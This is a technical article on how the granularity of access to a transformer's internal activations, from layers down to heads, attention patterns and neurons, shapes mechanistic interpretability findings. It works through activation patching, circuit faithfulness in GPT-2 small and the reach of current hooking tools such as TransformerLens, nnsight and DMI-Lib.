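# How the granularity of access to a model's internal computations shapes interpretability findings

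## Which values does a transformer compute, and how do researchers test them?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour. Most of this work now concerns language models, which take in text and score every possible next word. To get from text to scores, a model computes a very large number of intermediate values called activations. These change with every input, unlike the model's weights, which are fixed by training. To explain an output, a researcher reads some activations, changes others, and looks at what happens to the scores.

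No study examines every activation in a model individually, so each study must choose the size of the units it analyzes. This size, called the granularity of the analysis, can range from a whole layer to a single number. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define mechanistic interpretability as the study of activations and weights "at different levels of granularity". The definition doesn't specify whether findings at different levels agree. A finding about a layer might disappear or change when researchers examine the layer's parts separately. Judging when this happens requires some knowledge of what those parts are.

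Almost all current language models are transformers, a design introduced in 2017. The examples below use GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. It is tiny and weak by present standards, but many experiments on granularity used it, and its layers have the same basic structure as those of much larger models.

### One token through one layer

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In GPT-2 small, each vector has 768 numbers. The model has 12 layers, and each layer adds to the vector at every token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each layer has two modules, which are named blocks of the model's code. The first is an attention layer, which moves information between token positions, and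 the second is an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which transforms each position separately.

The formulas that follow keep close to those of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, and leave out most bias terms, the learned constants that a layer adds. Let $x_i$ be the residual stream at position $i$ as it enters a layer. The layer begins by normalising it:

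$$\hat{x}_i = \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the mean of the 768 entries, $\sigma_i$ is their standard deviation (the scale), $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned weights, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Many analyses treat the scale as a constant so that the rest of the step can be folded into the next weight matrix. This is an approximation, since any change to the stream can also change the scale. Llama 2 and many later models use a simpler version, RMSNorm, which skips subtracting the mean and divides by the root mean square.

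The normalised vector goes to 12 attention heads, which work in parallel. Each head multiplies it by three weight matrices of its own to get a query, a key and a value, each 64 numbers long:

$$q_i = \hat{x}_i W_Q, \qquad k_j = \hat{x}_j W_K, \qquad v_j = \hat{x}_j W_V$$

The head then compares the query at position $i$ with the key at every position $j$ up to and including $i$. The result is the attention score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. These weights are the attention pattern:

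$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{64}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

Softmax turns attention scores of 4, 2 and 0 for three positions into weights of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. Scores of 14, 12 and 10 give the same weights, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. A researcher who sees only the weights therefore cannot recover the scores.

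Next the head averages the values, using the pattern as weights, and multiplies the 64-number result by an output matrix to bring it back to 768 numbers:

$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j, \qquad h_i = z_i W_O$$

The vector $z_i$ is the head's weighted sum and $h_i$ is the head output. The attention output is the sum of all 12 head outputs plus one bias term. In the notation of *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023), that bias carries a layer index but no head index, so a split of the attention output into heads leaves a small constant that belongs to none of them. The layer adds the attention output to the stream:

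$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i + \sum_{r=1}^{12} h_i^{r} + b_O$$

The head's four matrices fall into two pairs. $W_Q$ and $W_K$ affect the result only through their product, the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. $W_V$ and $W_O$ likewise form the OV circuit, which determines what the head adds to the stream once it attends somewhere. The model's code computes queries and keys, but Elhage and colleagues point out that one can compute the attention pattern directly from the residual stream and the QK product without them. The list of intermediate values therefore depends a little on how one writes the computation down.

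The MLP normalises $x_i^{\text{mid}}$ with a scale of its own, giving $\hat{x}_i^{\text{mid}}$, and then computes

$$n_i = g(\hat{x}_i^{\text{mid}} W_{\text{in}}), \qquad m_i = n_i W_{\text{out}}$$

The function $g$ acts on each number separately. In GPT-2 it is a smooth curve called GELU that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones to nearly zero. The hidden activation $n_i$ has 3,072 entries, four times the width of the stream, and each entry is a neuron. The second matrix, the down-projection, turns them into the MLP output $m_i$, and the stream leaves the layer as $x_i^{\text{mid}} + m_i$. Many newer models use a gated MLP, which Barez and colleagues note for Llama 3. It has two input matrices, and the hidden activation is the product of their results:

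$$n_i = g(\hat{x}_i^{\text{mid}} W_{\text{gate}}) \odot (\hat{x}_i^{\text{mid}} W_{\text{up}})$$

A neuron in such a model can be near zero either because its gate is closed or because the other factor is small.

After the twelfth layer, the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by a final matrix to get one score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary. Because the stream is a sum, the logits are also a sum if we ignore the last normalisation. Ferrando and colleagues write them as the sum of one contribution from each head, one from each MLP and one from the original token vector. This decomposition is the main reason researchers can ask how much a single head contributed to an answer.

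### How many nodes there are

Researchers sometimes treat the model as a network of connected units, called nodes. The number of nodes in GPT-2 small's twelve layers varies widely depending on how the researchers divide the layers.

| What counts as one node | Nodes in GPT-2 small | Numbers per node, at one token position |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream after each layer | 12 | 768 |
| Module output (attention layer or MLP) | 24 | 768 |
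| Component (144 heads and 12 MLPs) | 156 | 768 |
| Query, key or value of one head | 432 | 64 |
| MLP neuron | 36,864 | 1 |

An analyst who treats each token position separately multiplies these figures by the length of the prompt. The number of connections grows faster than the number of nodes, because each component's output can reach every later component through the residual stream. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, counted about 32,000 connections in GPT-2 small. The gap between the number of components and the number of neurons is even wider in somewhat larger open models. The models in Li and Subramani's *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which have two to four billion parameters, contain 234 to 1,188 components and 229,376 to 350,208 neurons.

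The meaning of "neuron" varies between papers. Ferrando and colleagues use it only for the entries of the MLP's hidden activation, which is also its meaning in the table above. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, use it for any single coordinate of any layer or module output. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, count neurons in both linear layers of the MLP and in the attention layers. When two papers report the share of neurons that matter for a task, they may therefore be referring to different sets of values.

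### The ladder of access

Researchers cannot always see all of these values. Access comes in levels, and each level lets them distinguish things they could not tell apart at the one before.

A researcher with access only to a model's outputs can vary the prompt and compare the answers. With access to the residual stream between layers, the researcher can subtract the stream before a layer from the stream after it to get everything the layer added, but not how much came from attention and how much from the MLP. Module outputs separate these two contributions, but the attention output combines 12 heads, and a sum of 12 vectors does not determine the individual vectors. Access to single heads separates them. If a head's output changes from one prompt to another, however, the output alone does not show whether the head attended to a different token or picked up different content from the same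 one. Telling these apart requires access to sub-operations, the computations inside a module whose results are not the module's own input or output. These include the queries, keys, scores, pattern and values of a head, and the gate and neurons of an MLP.

Anyone with the weights and the residual stream entering a layer at every position can recompute all the values inside that layer. So the ladder describes which values a tool exposes directly, and it matters most in experiments that change a value inside a running model.

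Some of the most popular units in current research are derived from the values a transformer computes. A direction is a weighted combination of many activations, for instance 0.6 times one coordinate plus 0.8 times another. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train to split activations into a large set of such directions, which they call features. Mueller and colleagues stress that the coefficients in these combinations are not part of the model's own computation and have to be learned and added separately. There are also infinitely many possible directions, so researchers can't go through them all as they can with neurons. The word "feature" is used loosely and, according to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), can refer to a neuron, a direction, an element of an SAE's dictionary or a node in a circuit. In every case the analysis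 starts from a value the model itself computes, so the analyst first has to choose which value to decompose.

A tool may let researchers read a value without letting them change it. Reading a value means getting a copy of it. Changing it means replacing it while the model runs, so that all later steps use the replacement. For example, a tool may display a copy of the attention pattern but offer no way to edit the pattern itself. Analysts decide how to group values into nodes, whatever the tool allows. They can treat the 3,072 neurons of one MLP as 3,072 nodes or as one.

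Researchers with access to a complete model may still test only some of the values it computes. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, the best-known circuit study of GPT-2 small, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) had this access but defined each node as one attention head at one token position. They used queries, keys and values only as places where an earlier head might influence a later one, and they never intervened on an MLP or a normalisation step in their main experiments.

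### One pair of prompts

Wang and colleagues studied indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small. The model is given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". They measured performance by the logit difference, which in this example is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the correct name the higher logit 99.3% of the time, and the logit difference averaged 3.56.

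In an illustrative example, a model receives the clean prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and produces logits of 18 for "Mary" and 14 for "John", a difference of 4. The corrupted prompt keeps the grammar but uses three unrelated names: "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Peter gave a drink to". Here the model has no reason to favour either "Mary" or "John", so the difference between their logits is about 0.

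In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt and stores the output of one head at the last token. The researcher then runs the model on the clean prompt, replacing the head's output with the stored vector and letting all later layers compute as usual. If the logit difference falls from 4 to 3, the head accounts for a quarter of the gap on this pair. Patching from the clean run into the corrupted one might raise the difference from 0 to only 0.6. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call the first direction noising and the second denoising. They warn that noising tests whether the behaviour needs the activation, while denoising tests whether the activation is enough to restore the behaviour. When an answer requires two heads together, noising either one breaks it, but denoising either one alone restores nothing. When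 either head is enough by itself, noising one leaves the answer intact and denoising one restores it.

The choice of corrupted prompt also limits what patching can find. Suppose the corrupted sentence were "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". A name still occurs twice, so a head that registers only whether a name is repeated would produce the same output on both prompts, and swapping its output would have no effect. If the corrupted sentence instead has three different names, the head's output changes and patching detects it.

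Ablation removes an activation's contribution without a matching second prompt. The simplest method sets the activation to zero. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, and suggested that later parts of the model may rely on an activation's average value, which zeroing also removes. They instead replaced the activation with its mean over many three-name sentences built from the same template. This removes the part of a head's output that specifies which name to produce and keeps what is constant across the sentences, such as the fact that the head outputs a name. In the example, zeroing the head might reduce the logit difference to 2.6, whereas using the mean reduces it to 3, so the head's apparent importance differs by 40% between the two methods.

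Patching one node at a time takes one run of the model per node and prompt pair, which means 156 runs for the components of GPT-2 small and 36,864 for its neurons. Fine-grained studies therefore usually rely on attribution, a cheaper estimate of what patching would do. It multiplies the difference between the two activations by the gradient, which measures how fast the logit difference $L$ changes when the activation $a$ changes slightly:

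$$\text{estimated effect} = (a_{\text{corrupt}} - a_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial a}$$

For an activation with two coordinates, a difference of $(-2, 1)$ and a gradient of $(0.7, 0.2)$ give an estimate of $-1.2$, while the true effect of patching might be $-1$. One forward and one backward pass give the estimates for every node at once, but the formula treats the model as linear between the two activations. A common refinement averages the gradient over several points on the straight line between them. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) recommend this refinement as the default in *CircuitKIT*, a software library for this kind of work.

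### From single nodes to a circuit

An edge is the influence of one node on another. Wang and colleagues developed path patching to test edges. It changes only what one head passes to a chosen target, such as the query of a later head, and holds the other heads at their clean values. A circuit is the set of nodes and edges that a researcher claims produces a behaviour. Wang and colleagues' circuit for IOI has 26 heads.

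Researchers test a circuit's faithfulness by ablating every node outside it and measuring how much of the behaviour remains. When Wang and colleagues set every attention head outside their circuit to its mean value, the average logit difference fell by 0.46 from 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. That figure covers only attention heads, because the analysis did not treat MLPs as nodes and left them all running. The model could no longer do the task when Wang and colleagues knocked out every MLP after the first layer. If the circuit also had to include the specific MLPs the task requires, or the neurons within them, its score could well be different.

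Faithfulness also depends on the ablation method used to measure it. Seth and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing the ablation method reversed the ranking of circuit-finding methods. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that changing the metric or the way the prompt is corrupted could also lead to different interpretations. A comparison between coarse and fine nodes is informative only if the prompts, metric and ablation stay the same, since a change in any of them could account for a disagreement.

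Even with all of that held constant, some numbers depend on how finely researchers divide the model. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit are 18% of the heads in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues report 1.1% because they count each head at each token position separately. Both figures are correct, but the second makes the behaviour seem more localised.

Other differences are substantive. Haider and colleagues searched for an IOI circuit in GPT-2, treating blocks, heads and neurons as nested nodes. Three earlier methods had kept all 12 MLPs. Theirs removed half of them and 73.6% of the neurons in the first MLP layer, and the model still picked the right name 95.8% of the time. Li and Subramani found across six tasks that circuits of neurons were task-specific, while circuits of heads and MLPs mostly were not.

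Conmy and colleagues list the choice of granularity as a step in circuit research, one that researchers repeat until the explanation satisfies them. Researchers usually publish the circuit at the granularity they settled on. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) argues that an analysis is doomed from the start if it makes the wrong assumptions about a network's basic units. That may be too strong, since a coarse description can be correct but incomplete. Still, a conclusion that a particular part of a model produces a particular behaviour might change if researchers divided the model into different nodes.

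## Which of these values can current tools reach?

Researchers usually run open language models in PyTorch, a library that represents a model as a tree of modules. Each layer is a module, as are the attention layer inside it and the weight matrices inside that. Researchers read or change an activation by attaching a hook to one of these modules. A pre-hook receives the module's input, a forward hook receives its output, and either can return a replacement value.

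PyTorch runs hooks only when the model calls a module, so a standard hook can't run in the ordinary Python code between those calls. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a main reason for building a different kind of hook. A simplified attention module shows which values standard hooks can't reach. Here `@` means matrix multiplication, and the mask stops a token from attending to later ones.

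```python
class Attention(nn.Module):
    def forward(self, x):
        q = split_heads(self.q_proj(x))
        k = split_heads(self.k_proj(x))
        v = split_heads(self.v_proj(x))
        scores = q @ k.transpose(-1, -2) / sqrt(64)
        pattern = (scores + mask).softmax(dim=-1)
        z = pattern @ v
        return self.o_proj(merge_heads(z))
```

The four names that begin with `self.` are modules, so hooks on the first three reach the queries, keys and values. A pre-hook on `o_proj` reaches the weighted sums of all 12 heads in a GPT-2 small layer, concatenated into 768 numbers. Splitting these into groups of 64 separates the heads, even though no module corresponds to a single head. The attention scores and the pattern are local variables that are never the input or output of a module, so module hooks can't reach them, and Python discards them when the function returns.

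The programmer decides where these boundaries fall. If the softmax in this code were a module, a standard hook could reach the pattern. GPT-2's code computes queries, keys and values with one combined matrix, so the module outputs a single vector of 2,304 numbers that the researcher has to split into queries, keys and values. Llama models rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position before comparing them. A hook on `q_proj` in a Llama model therefore returns the query before the rotation, while the head uses the rotated query.

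Neurons happen to lie on a module boundary, because an MLP's hidden activation is the input to its down-projection. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) used this to set three neurons in layer 16 of Llama 3 8B to a high value. Given the prompt "The truth is the", the model then continued with "lie". So quite fine-grained work is possible at module boundaries. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) presents a library, hookbox, whose settings range from the outputs of whole blocks to every projection of every head. But hookbox's locations come from the model's list of named modules, which doesn't include the softmax in code like the above.

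### Adding hook points to the model

One way to reach the pattern is to change the code. TransformerLens, a library that Neel Nanda and Joseph Bloom released in 2022, did this by reimplementing each supported model with extra modules called hook points. A hook point returns its input unchanged and exists only so that a hook can attach to it. In the code above, the softmax line would become:

```python
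pattern = self.hook_pattern((scores + mask).softmax(dim=-1))
```

Someone had to write this second version for every model. In *TransformerLens 3.0*, Larson (2026) describes the problems this caused for maintainers. Support for new models lagged behind the field, and any difference from the original code on Hugging Face, the main public repository of models, was a possible source of bugs. A researcher could in effect be studying a slightly different model from the one people use.

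Version 3.0, released in April 2026, keeps the Hugging Face model and wraps it. For each architecture, an adapter records which original module serves as the attention layer, the MLP and so on, and attaches hook points with uniform names. Larson counts 48 supported architectures and 9,000 models, compared with roughly two dozen model families when version 2.0 was released. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* lists hook points for each head's queries, keys and values, the scores before softmax, the pattern after it, and the MLP's hidden layer before its nonlinear function. For GPT-2-style attention, the wrapper itself computes the pattern from the scores, so some of the attention code apparently still replaces the original. The project tests each adapter by comparing its outputs with the Hugging Face model's.

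The new version also changed what some hook points return. The old loader, which TransformerLens' *Model Tables* marks as deprecated, adjusted the weights by default without changing the model's predictions. It folded the learned weights of each normalisation step into the next matrix and centred each vector that a layer writes to the residual stream, so that its entries average zero. Centring doesn't affect GPT-2's output because the model's normalisation subtracts the mean anyway. The new loader keeps the raw weights unless the user asks for the old processing, according to TransformerLens' migration guide.

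This can greatly change the results of an analysis that compares activations directly. For example, the residual stream vectors $(5, 1, 3)$ and $(1, 5, 3)$ have a cosine similarity of $19/35$, or about 0.54. Cosine similarity is a standard measure of whether two vectors point the same way. Centring turns the vectors into $(2, -2, 0)$ and $(-2, 2, 0)$, whose similarity is $-1$. If an old notebook reads the same hook name through the new loader, two vectors that used to look opposite could therefore look similar, even though the model's predictions are the same.

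### Tracing and logging operations

nnsight, the library of Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, leaves the model's code alone. The researcher writes a block of Python that refers to internal values as though they already existed, and the library carries out those reads and edits while the model runs. The same block can run on a remote server called NDIF, which hosts models too large for most researchers' own machines. In 2024 the library gave access to the inputs, outputs and gradients of modules, and so stopped at the same boundaries as standard hooks. The current nnsight, version 0.8.4 of November 2026, also has a feature called `.source`, which lets the researcher refer to operations inside a module's own code.

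nnterp, a wrapper around nnsight, uses this feature to reach the attention pattern. Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, describes the weakness of the approach: it depends on the exact text of the model's code, so renaming a variable in a new Hugging Face release can break it. Dumas found no working access to the pattern for some models, and listed queries, keys, values and the inner activations of MLPs as future work. Where access does work, the researcher can edit as well as read. An example in nnterp's *Advanced Features* sets every token's attention to the first token to zero and rescales the remaining weights to add up to one. Applied to weights of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, this gives 0, 0.881 and 0.119. No edit to the attention layer's input would reliably do that, because changing the input would also change the values.

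Tracing also has smaller drawbacks. According to nnterp's *NNsight Best Practices*, a researcher must request values in the order the model computes them, so asking for layer 2 before layer 1 causes an error.

TorchLens (Taylor and Kriegeskorte, 2023) is more exhaustive. It was built to record the result of every operation in a PyTorch model's run, whether or not the operation belongs to a module, and to map how the operations connect. Using it takes one line of code and no changes to the model. The package is for extracting activations and displaying the model's structure, so it is a good way to find out what values exist, but a researcher who wants to patch one of them would normally use another tool.

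Recording everything also takes a lot of memory. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the attention patterns of GPT-2 small contain about 151 million numbers, including the zeros where a token can't attend to later ones. The residual stream, recorded after each of the 12 layers, contains 9.4 million in total. The number of attention weights grows with the square of the prompt's length, while the size of the residual stream grows linearly.

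### What fast inference hides

These tools work best on a model that runs one operation at a time, which programmers call eager execution. Companies that serve models to users need something much faster, and so do researchers who want activations from very large models. Goodfire's *interpretability infra at frontier scale* gives the example of collecting activations on 3 billion tokens, which would take 347 days at 100 tokens per second. Goodfire turned to an inference engine, a program that runs models at high speed across many processors, and found that it could not simply hook the model and save the results.

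Part of the difficulty is that fast engines never store the attention pattern. In eager execution, the processor writes all the scores to its main memory, reads them back to apply softmax, writes the pattern, and reads that back to average the values. Moving this data takes longer than the arithmetic. A fused kernel is a single program for the processor that does all these steps together. The best-known one, FlashAttention, goes through the earlier tokens in blocks and keeps only running totals. For one head at position $i$, let $m$ be the largest score so far. The kernel maintains

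$$\ell = \sum_j e^{s_{ij} - m}, \qquad u = \sum_j e^{s_{ij} - m}\, v_j$$

and rescales both totals whenever a larger score turns up. At the end, the weighted sum is $z_i = u / \ell$. With scores of 4, 2 and 0, the total $\ell$ is $1 + 0.135 + 0.018 = 1.154$, and the result is $(v_1 + 0.135\,v_2 + 0.018\,v_3)/1.154$. This is the same average that weights of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016 would give, but the kernel never writes out those weights. Logging every PyTorch operation doesn't help, because PyTorch treats the whole kernel as one operation. To read the pattern, nnterp makes the model use the slower eager attention.

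Compilers cause a related problem. PyTorch's compiler merges neighbouring operations where it can, so a value that exists in the source code may never exist in memory when the compiled model runs. Engines also record a sequence of processor instructions, called a CUDA graph, and replay it for each new token without going back to Python, so a Python hook can't run during the replay. PyTorch's *Printing and Inspecting Tensors Inside torch.compile* (2026) describes special operators for inspecting tensors in compiled code, including one that prints a tensor in the forward pass and another that logs the size of gradients.

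Yu and colleagues' library, DMI-Lib, puts the hook into the compiled program. Like a TransformerLens hook point, the hook is a module that returns its input unchanged, but it also has the graphics processor copy that input into a reserved area of the processor's memory. A separate process moves the copies out while the model keeps running. The hook needs no Python while the model runs, so the compiler and the recorded instructions can include it.

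### Does inserting a hook change the model?

Even a hook that only reads a value can change the computation. To copy the value, the processor has to write it to memory in the model's storage format, and the compiler can no longer merge the operations before and after it. Most models now store numbers in a 16-bit format called bf16, in which the next number after 1 is about 1.008. A query entry of 1.003 might otherwise have passed to the next operation at higher precision, but storing it rounds it to 1.

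Yu and colleagues tested this by adding hooks to a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters and checking whether its output stayed identical to the last bit.

| Value at the hook | Output in bf16 | Output in 32-bit format |
|---|---|---|
| Queries and keys | Changed | Identical |
| Values, weighted sum and attention output | Identical | Identical |
| Attention scores and pattern | No access | No access |
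| MLP input, hidden activation and output | Identical | Identical |
| Final normalisation and logits | Identical | Identical |

The hooks on queries and keys changed the output because they broke up operations that the compiler would have merged. Yu and colleagues call the differences small. Their test records only whether the output changed, so it doesn't show whether the change could affect an interpretability result. A researcher can guard against such an effect fairly easily by keeping the same hooks in both the clean and patched runs, so that both include the same rounding.

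The effect on speed is much larger. With seven hooks per layer in three models of 4 to 14 billion parameters, standard PyTorch hooks added 47% to the running time on average, nnsight added 62%, and DMI-Lib added 3.6%. These figures include copying the values off the graphics processor. In a separate test, Yu and colleagues replaced their hook mechanism with ordinary Python callbacks, and the overhead on each newly generated token rose from 5% to 64%. Almost all of this came from slower computation rather than from moving data, which suggests that Python hooks slow the model mainly by disabling the engine's optimisations.

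With all 325 hooks active, including those on attention patterns, DMI-Lib's overhead was between 575% and 726%, because the patterns contained more data than the connection to the main computer could carry. Reading the patterns also required eager attention. Yu and colleagues used that setting to run an IOI prompt through the small Qwen3 model and found a head in layer 2 that attends from a repeated name back to its first occurrence. The head resembles one of the types that Wang and colleagues described in GPT-2 small.

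Other projects, such as the plug-in vLLM Hook, add hooks to vLLM, a popular open-source inference engine. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a version released in November that builds its hooks into the engine's CUDA graphs by default and adds only a small overhead during generation. Yu and colleagues found the plug-in too slow for live use, with a delay before the first token 10 to 15 times the normal one, but they tested an early version and their finding is out of date. The November version can read hidden states (the residual stream), queries and keys. Its built-in editing tool covers only the hidden states, so a researcher can use it to see where a head attends but not to redirect the head.

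*Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) presents a library from the interpretability platform Neuronpedia with finer write access. It adds 34 standard points to vLLM where researchers can read and edit values, and it runs at close to production speed. Lin reports that vLLM on its own supports only the residual stream. The gap between what researchers can reach in a slow model and in a fast one has therefore narrowed considerably during 2026, but tools still can't read the attention pattern under fused attention unless they replace the kernel or recompute the pattern separately.

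### Reading the wrong value without noticing

A tool can also return a value other than the one the researcher wanted. Some Hugging Face layers return a tuple whose first item is the residual stream, while others return the residual stream alone as a tensor (an array of numbers). In version 4.54 of Hugging Face's library, layers in Llama and Qwen models switched from returning a tuple to returning a tensor. Dumas reports that this caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments.

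Many researchers had written `layer.output[0]` to take the first item of the tuple. Applied to a tensor, the same code takes the first prompt in the batch. Suppose a researcher runs eight prompts together and sets `layer.output[0][:] = 0` to ablate the layer. This zeroes the layer's output for all eight prompts if the output is a tuple, but only for the first prompt if it is a tensor. The program runs without an error, and if the layer matters equally on every prompt, its average measured effect is an eighth of the true one. Other code does produce an error. The patching example from Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues uses three indices on `layer.output[0]`, which PyTorch would reject because a single prompt's array has only two dimensions.

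Removing every `[0]` would not be safe either, because in the current nnsight a GPT-2 block returns a plain tensor but its attention module still returns a tuple. nnterp handles both forms. Whenever it loads a model, it checks that outputs have the expected shape, that each row of attention weights adds up to one, and that interventions change the result. These checks caught the Hugging Face change on the day it came out. Dumas calls them sanity checks, since a wrong value with the right shape could still pass.

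Names can mislead in the same way. TransformerLens' list of hook points describes `attn.hook_out` in one place as the residual stream after attention and in another as the attention layer's output. The two vectors have the same shape but differ by the incoming residual stream. A user can find out which one the code returns by subtracting that stream and comparing. Seth and colleagues' library, CircuitKIT, also uses "MLP neuron" for two different values.

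Engines split large models across several processors, so a hook on one processor may receive only some of the heads or part of a vector. DMI-Lib labels each piece so that the researcher can reassemble the full tensor. Engines also process several users' requests in a single batch, so *vLLM-Lens*, another plug-in for vLLM, applies its hooks to each sample separately.

### When several heads share one key

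The previous section described attention with a separate query, key and value for each head. Many newer models use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one key and one value to save memory. Among the models studied in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026), Gemma 2 2B has 8 query heads and 4 key-value heads, while Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B each have 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads.

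In Llama 3.1 8B, patching one key changes the attention scores of four heads at once. If the logit difference falls, the researcher can't tell which of the four was responsible. The TransformerLens setup that Wessel used avoids this by giving every query head its own copy of the key and value matrices, so that Llama has 32 keys that can be patched separately. But this also allows states that the original model could never be in, such as one head using a changed key while its three neighbours use the old one. The setup therefore seems fine for locating an effect, but less suitable for describing what the original model's keys do.

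Wessel patched the weighted sum $z$, which each query head computes separately even in these models. In Gemma 2 2B, Wessel took $z$ for 16 of the 208 heads from a prompt with ten examples of an abstract pattern and inserted it into a prompt with none. Accuracy on one version of the task rose from 1% to 56%, which is good evidence that these heads carry information about the abstract pattern. But patching $z$, like patching any head output, can't separate the effect of the attention pattern from the effect of the values.

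### What coarse access loses in principle

Let $u$ be a module's input at every token position, $\theta$ its weights, $w$ a value inside it and $y$ its output:

$$w = g(u, \theta), \qquad y = f(w, u, \theta)$$

A language model's layers normally involve no randomness after training, so $u$ and $\theta$ completely determine $w$. A researcher who has the weights and reads a module's input can therefore recompute whatever that reading leaves out.

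In one example, Ko and colleagues use vLLM Hook to detect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a model's input, by measuring how much certain heads attend to the original instructions. The fused kernel never stores the attention pattern, so vLLM Hook saves the queries and keys and recomputes the pattern for the selected heads afterwards. This also saves space. For a head with 64-number queries and keys on a 1,024-token prompt, the queries and keys take 131,072 numbers in total, compared with about a million for the full pattern.

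Recomputing a value requires the model's weights, which rules it out for closed models. It also requires the input at all earlier positions when the module is an attention head, because a head reads from them. Rounding may also make the recomputed values differ slightly from the originals. And although $u$ contains all the information in $w$, a simple analysis of $u$ might not find it. Researchers often test for information with a linear probe, a classifier that adds up weighted activations. Suppose two entries of $u$ are each $1$ or $-1$, and the module multiplies them. No linear probe on the two entries can determine whether their product is positive, but a linear probe on the product can.

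Access to the attention output alone is much weaker, because even a researcher who has the weights can separate the heads only if the model's dimensions allow it. GPT-2 small has 12 heads with 64 numbers each, so its output matrix maps 768 numbers to 768. If that matrix is invertible, the researcher can recover every head's weighted sum from the attention output. The same is possible in principle for Llama 3.1 8B, which maps 4,096 numbers to 4,096. Qwen 3 4B maps 4,096 numbers to 2,560, so changes to its heads' weighted sums along at least 1,536 independent directions have no effect on the output, and the researcher cannot recover them from it.

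Recovering the weighted sums would still not give the attention pattern. Even if the researcher also knew all the value vectors, a head's 64 numbers give only 64 equations, and a prompt longer than 65 tokens has more than 64 free attention weights. The MLP down-projection in GPT-2 small also has no inverse, because it reduces 3,072 neuron activations to 768 numbers.

Changing a value is different from reading it. Suppose a head attends to two tokens. On the clean prompt its attention weights (the pattern) are 0.8 and 0.2 and the values are 10 and 0, so it outputs 8. On the corrupted prompt the weights are 0.2 and 0.8 and the values are 5 and 0, so it outputs 1. Patching the head's output lowers it from 8 to 1, a fall of 7. Patching only the pattern gives $0.2 \times 10 = 2$, a fall of 6, and patching only the values gives $0.8 \times 5 = 4$, a fall of 4. You can't work out these separate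 effects by dividing up the 7, because the pattern and the values multiply each other and the effects add up to 10. Patching the head's input doesn't separate them either, because the queries, keys and values all depend on it.

A researcher with the weights can get around this by reading the module's input, recomputing the module outside the model with one inner step changed, and replacing the module's output with the result. If the edit affects a key or a value while the model is generating text, the researcher must also update the stored copy that later tokens will use. Apart from rounding, this has the same effect as editing the inner step directly, but it requires reimplementing the module, with the same risk of departing from the original that early TransformerLens had.

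## How can a coarse measurement miss a part that matters?

If two attention heads in the same layer contribute +2.0 and −1.8 to the logit difference, the layer as a whole contributes only +0.2. A researcher who measures only module outputs would probably conclude that the layer hardly matters, even though removing either head's contribution would change the logit difference by about 2.

A coarse measurement can also miss a part because later layers compensate when a researcher ablates it, or because a gradient estimate is close to zero when the true effect is large. Splitting a module into smaller units solves cancellation, at least at the level of those units, and access to the steps inside attention largely corrects the gradient estimates. Finer access shows which parts compensate but doesn't prevent the compensation.

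### When effects add up

The contributions in the example above are direct effects. A component's direct effect is what its output adds to the logits through the residual stream, without passing through any later head or MLP. Let $o_c$ be the output of component $c$ at the last token, $w$ the direction in the residual stream that raises "Mary" relative to "John", and $\sigma$ the scale by which the final normalisation divides the stream. Then

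$$\text{DE}_c = \frac{o_c \cdot w}{\sigma}$$

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) points out that direct effects add up across parts only if $\sigma$ keeps its value from the ordinary run. Effects of +2.0 and −1.8 then sum to exactly +0.2.

An ablation measures the total effect, which includes any changes in later layers, and total effects often don't add up. Suppose head A contributes +2.0, and head B, in a later layer, contributes −1.8 only because it detects A's output and opposes it. Without A, B has nothing to oppose, so ablating A lowers the logit difference by only 0.2. Ablating B raises it by 1.8. These changes sum to +1.6, but ablating both heads together gives −0.2. If $I$ is the change that an ablation causes, then

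$$I(A, B) = I(A) + I(B) + r_{AB}$$

where $r_{AB}$ is the interaction between the heads, here −1.8. Heads in the same layer can't read each other's outputs, but they can still interact through later layers that read both.

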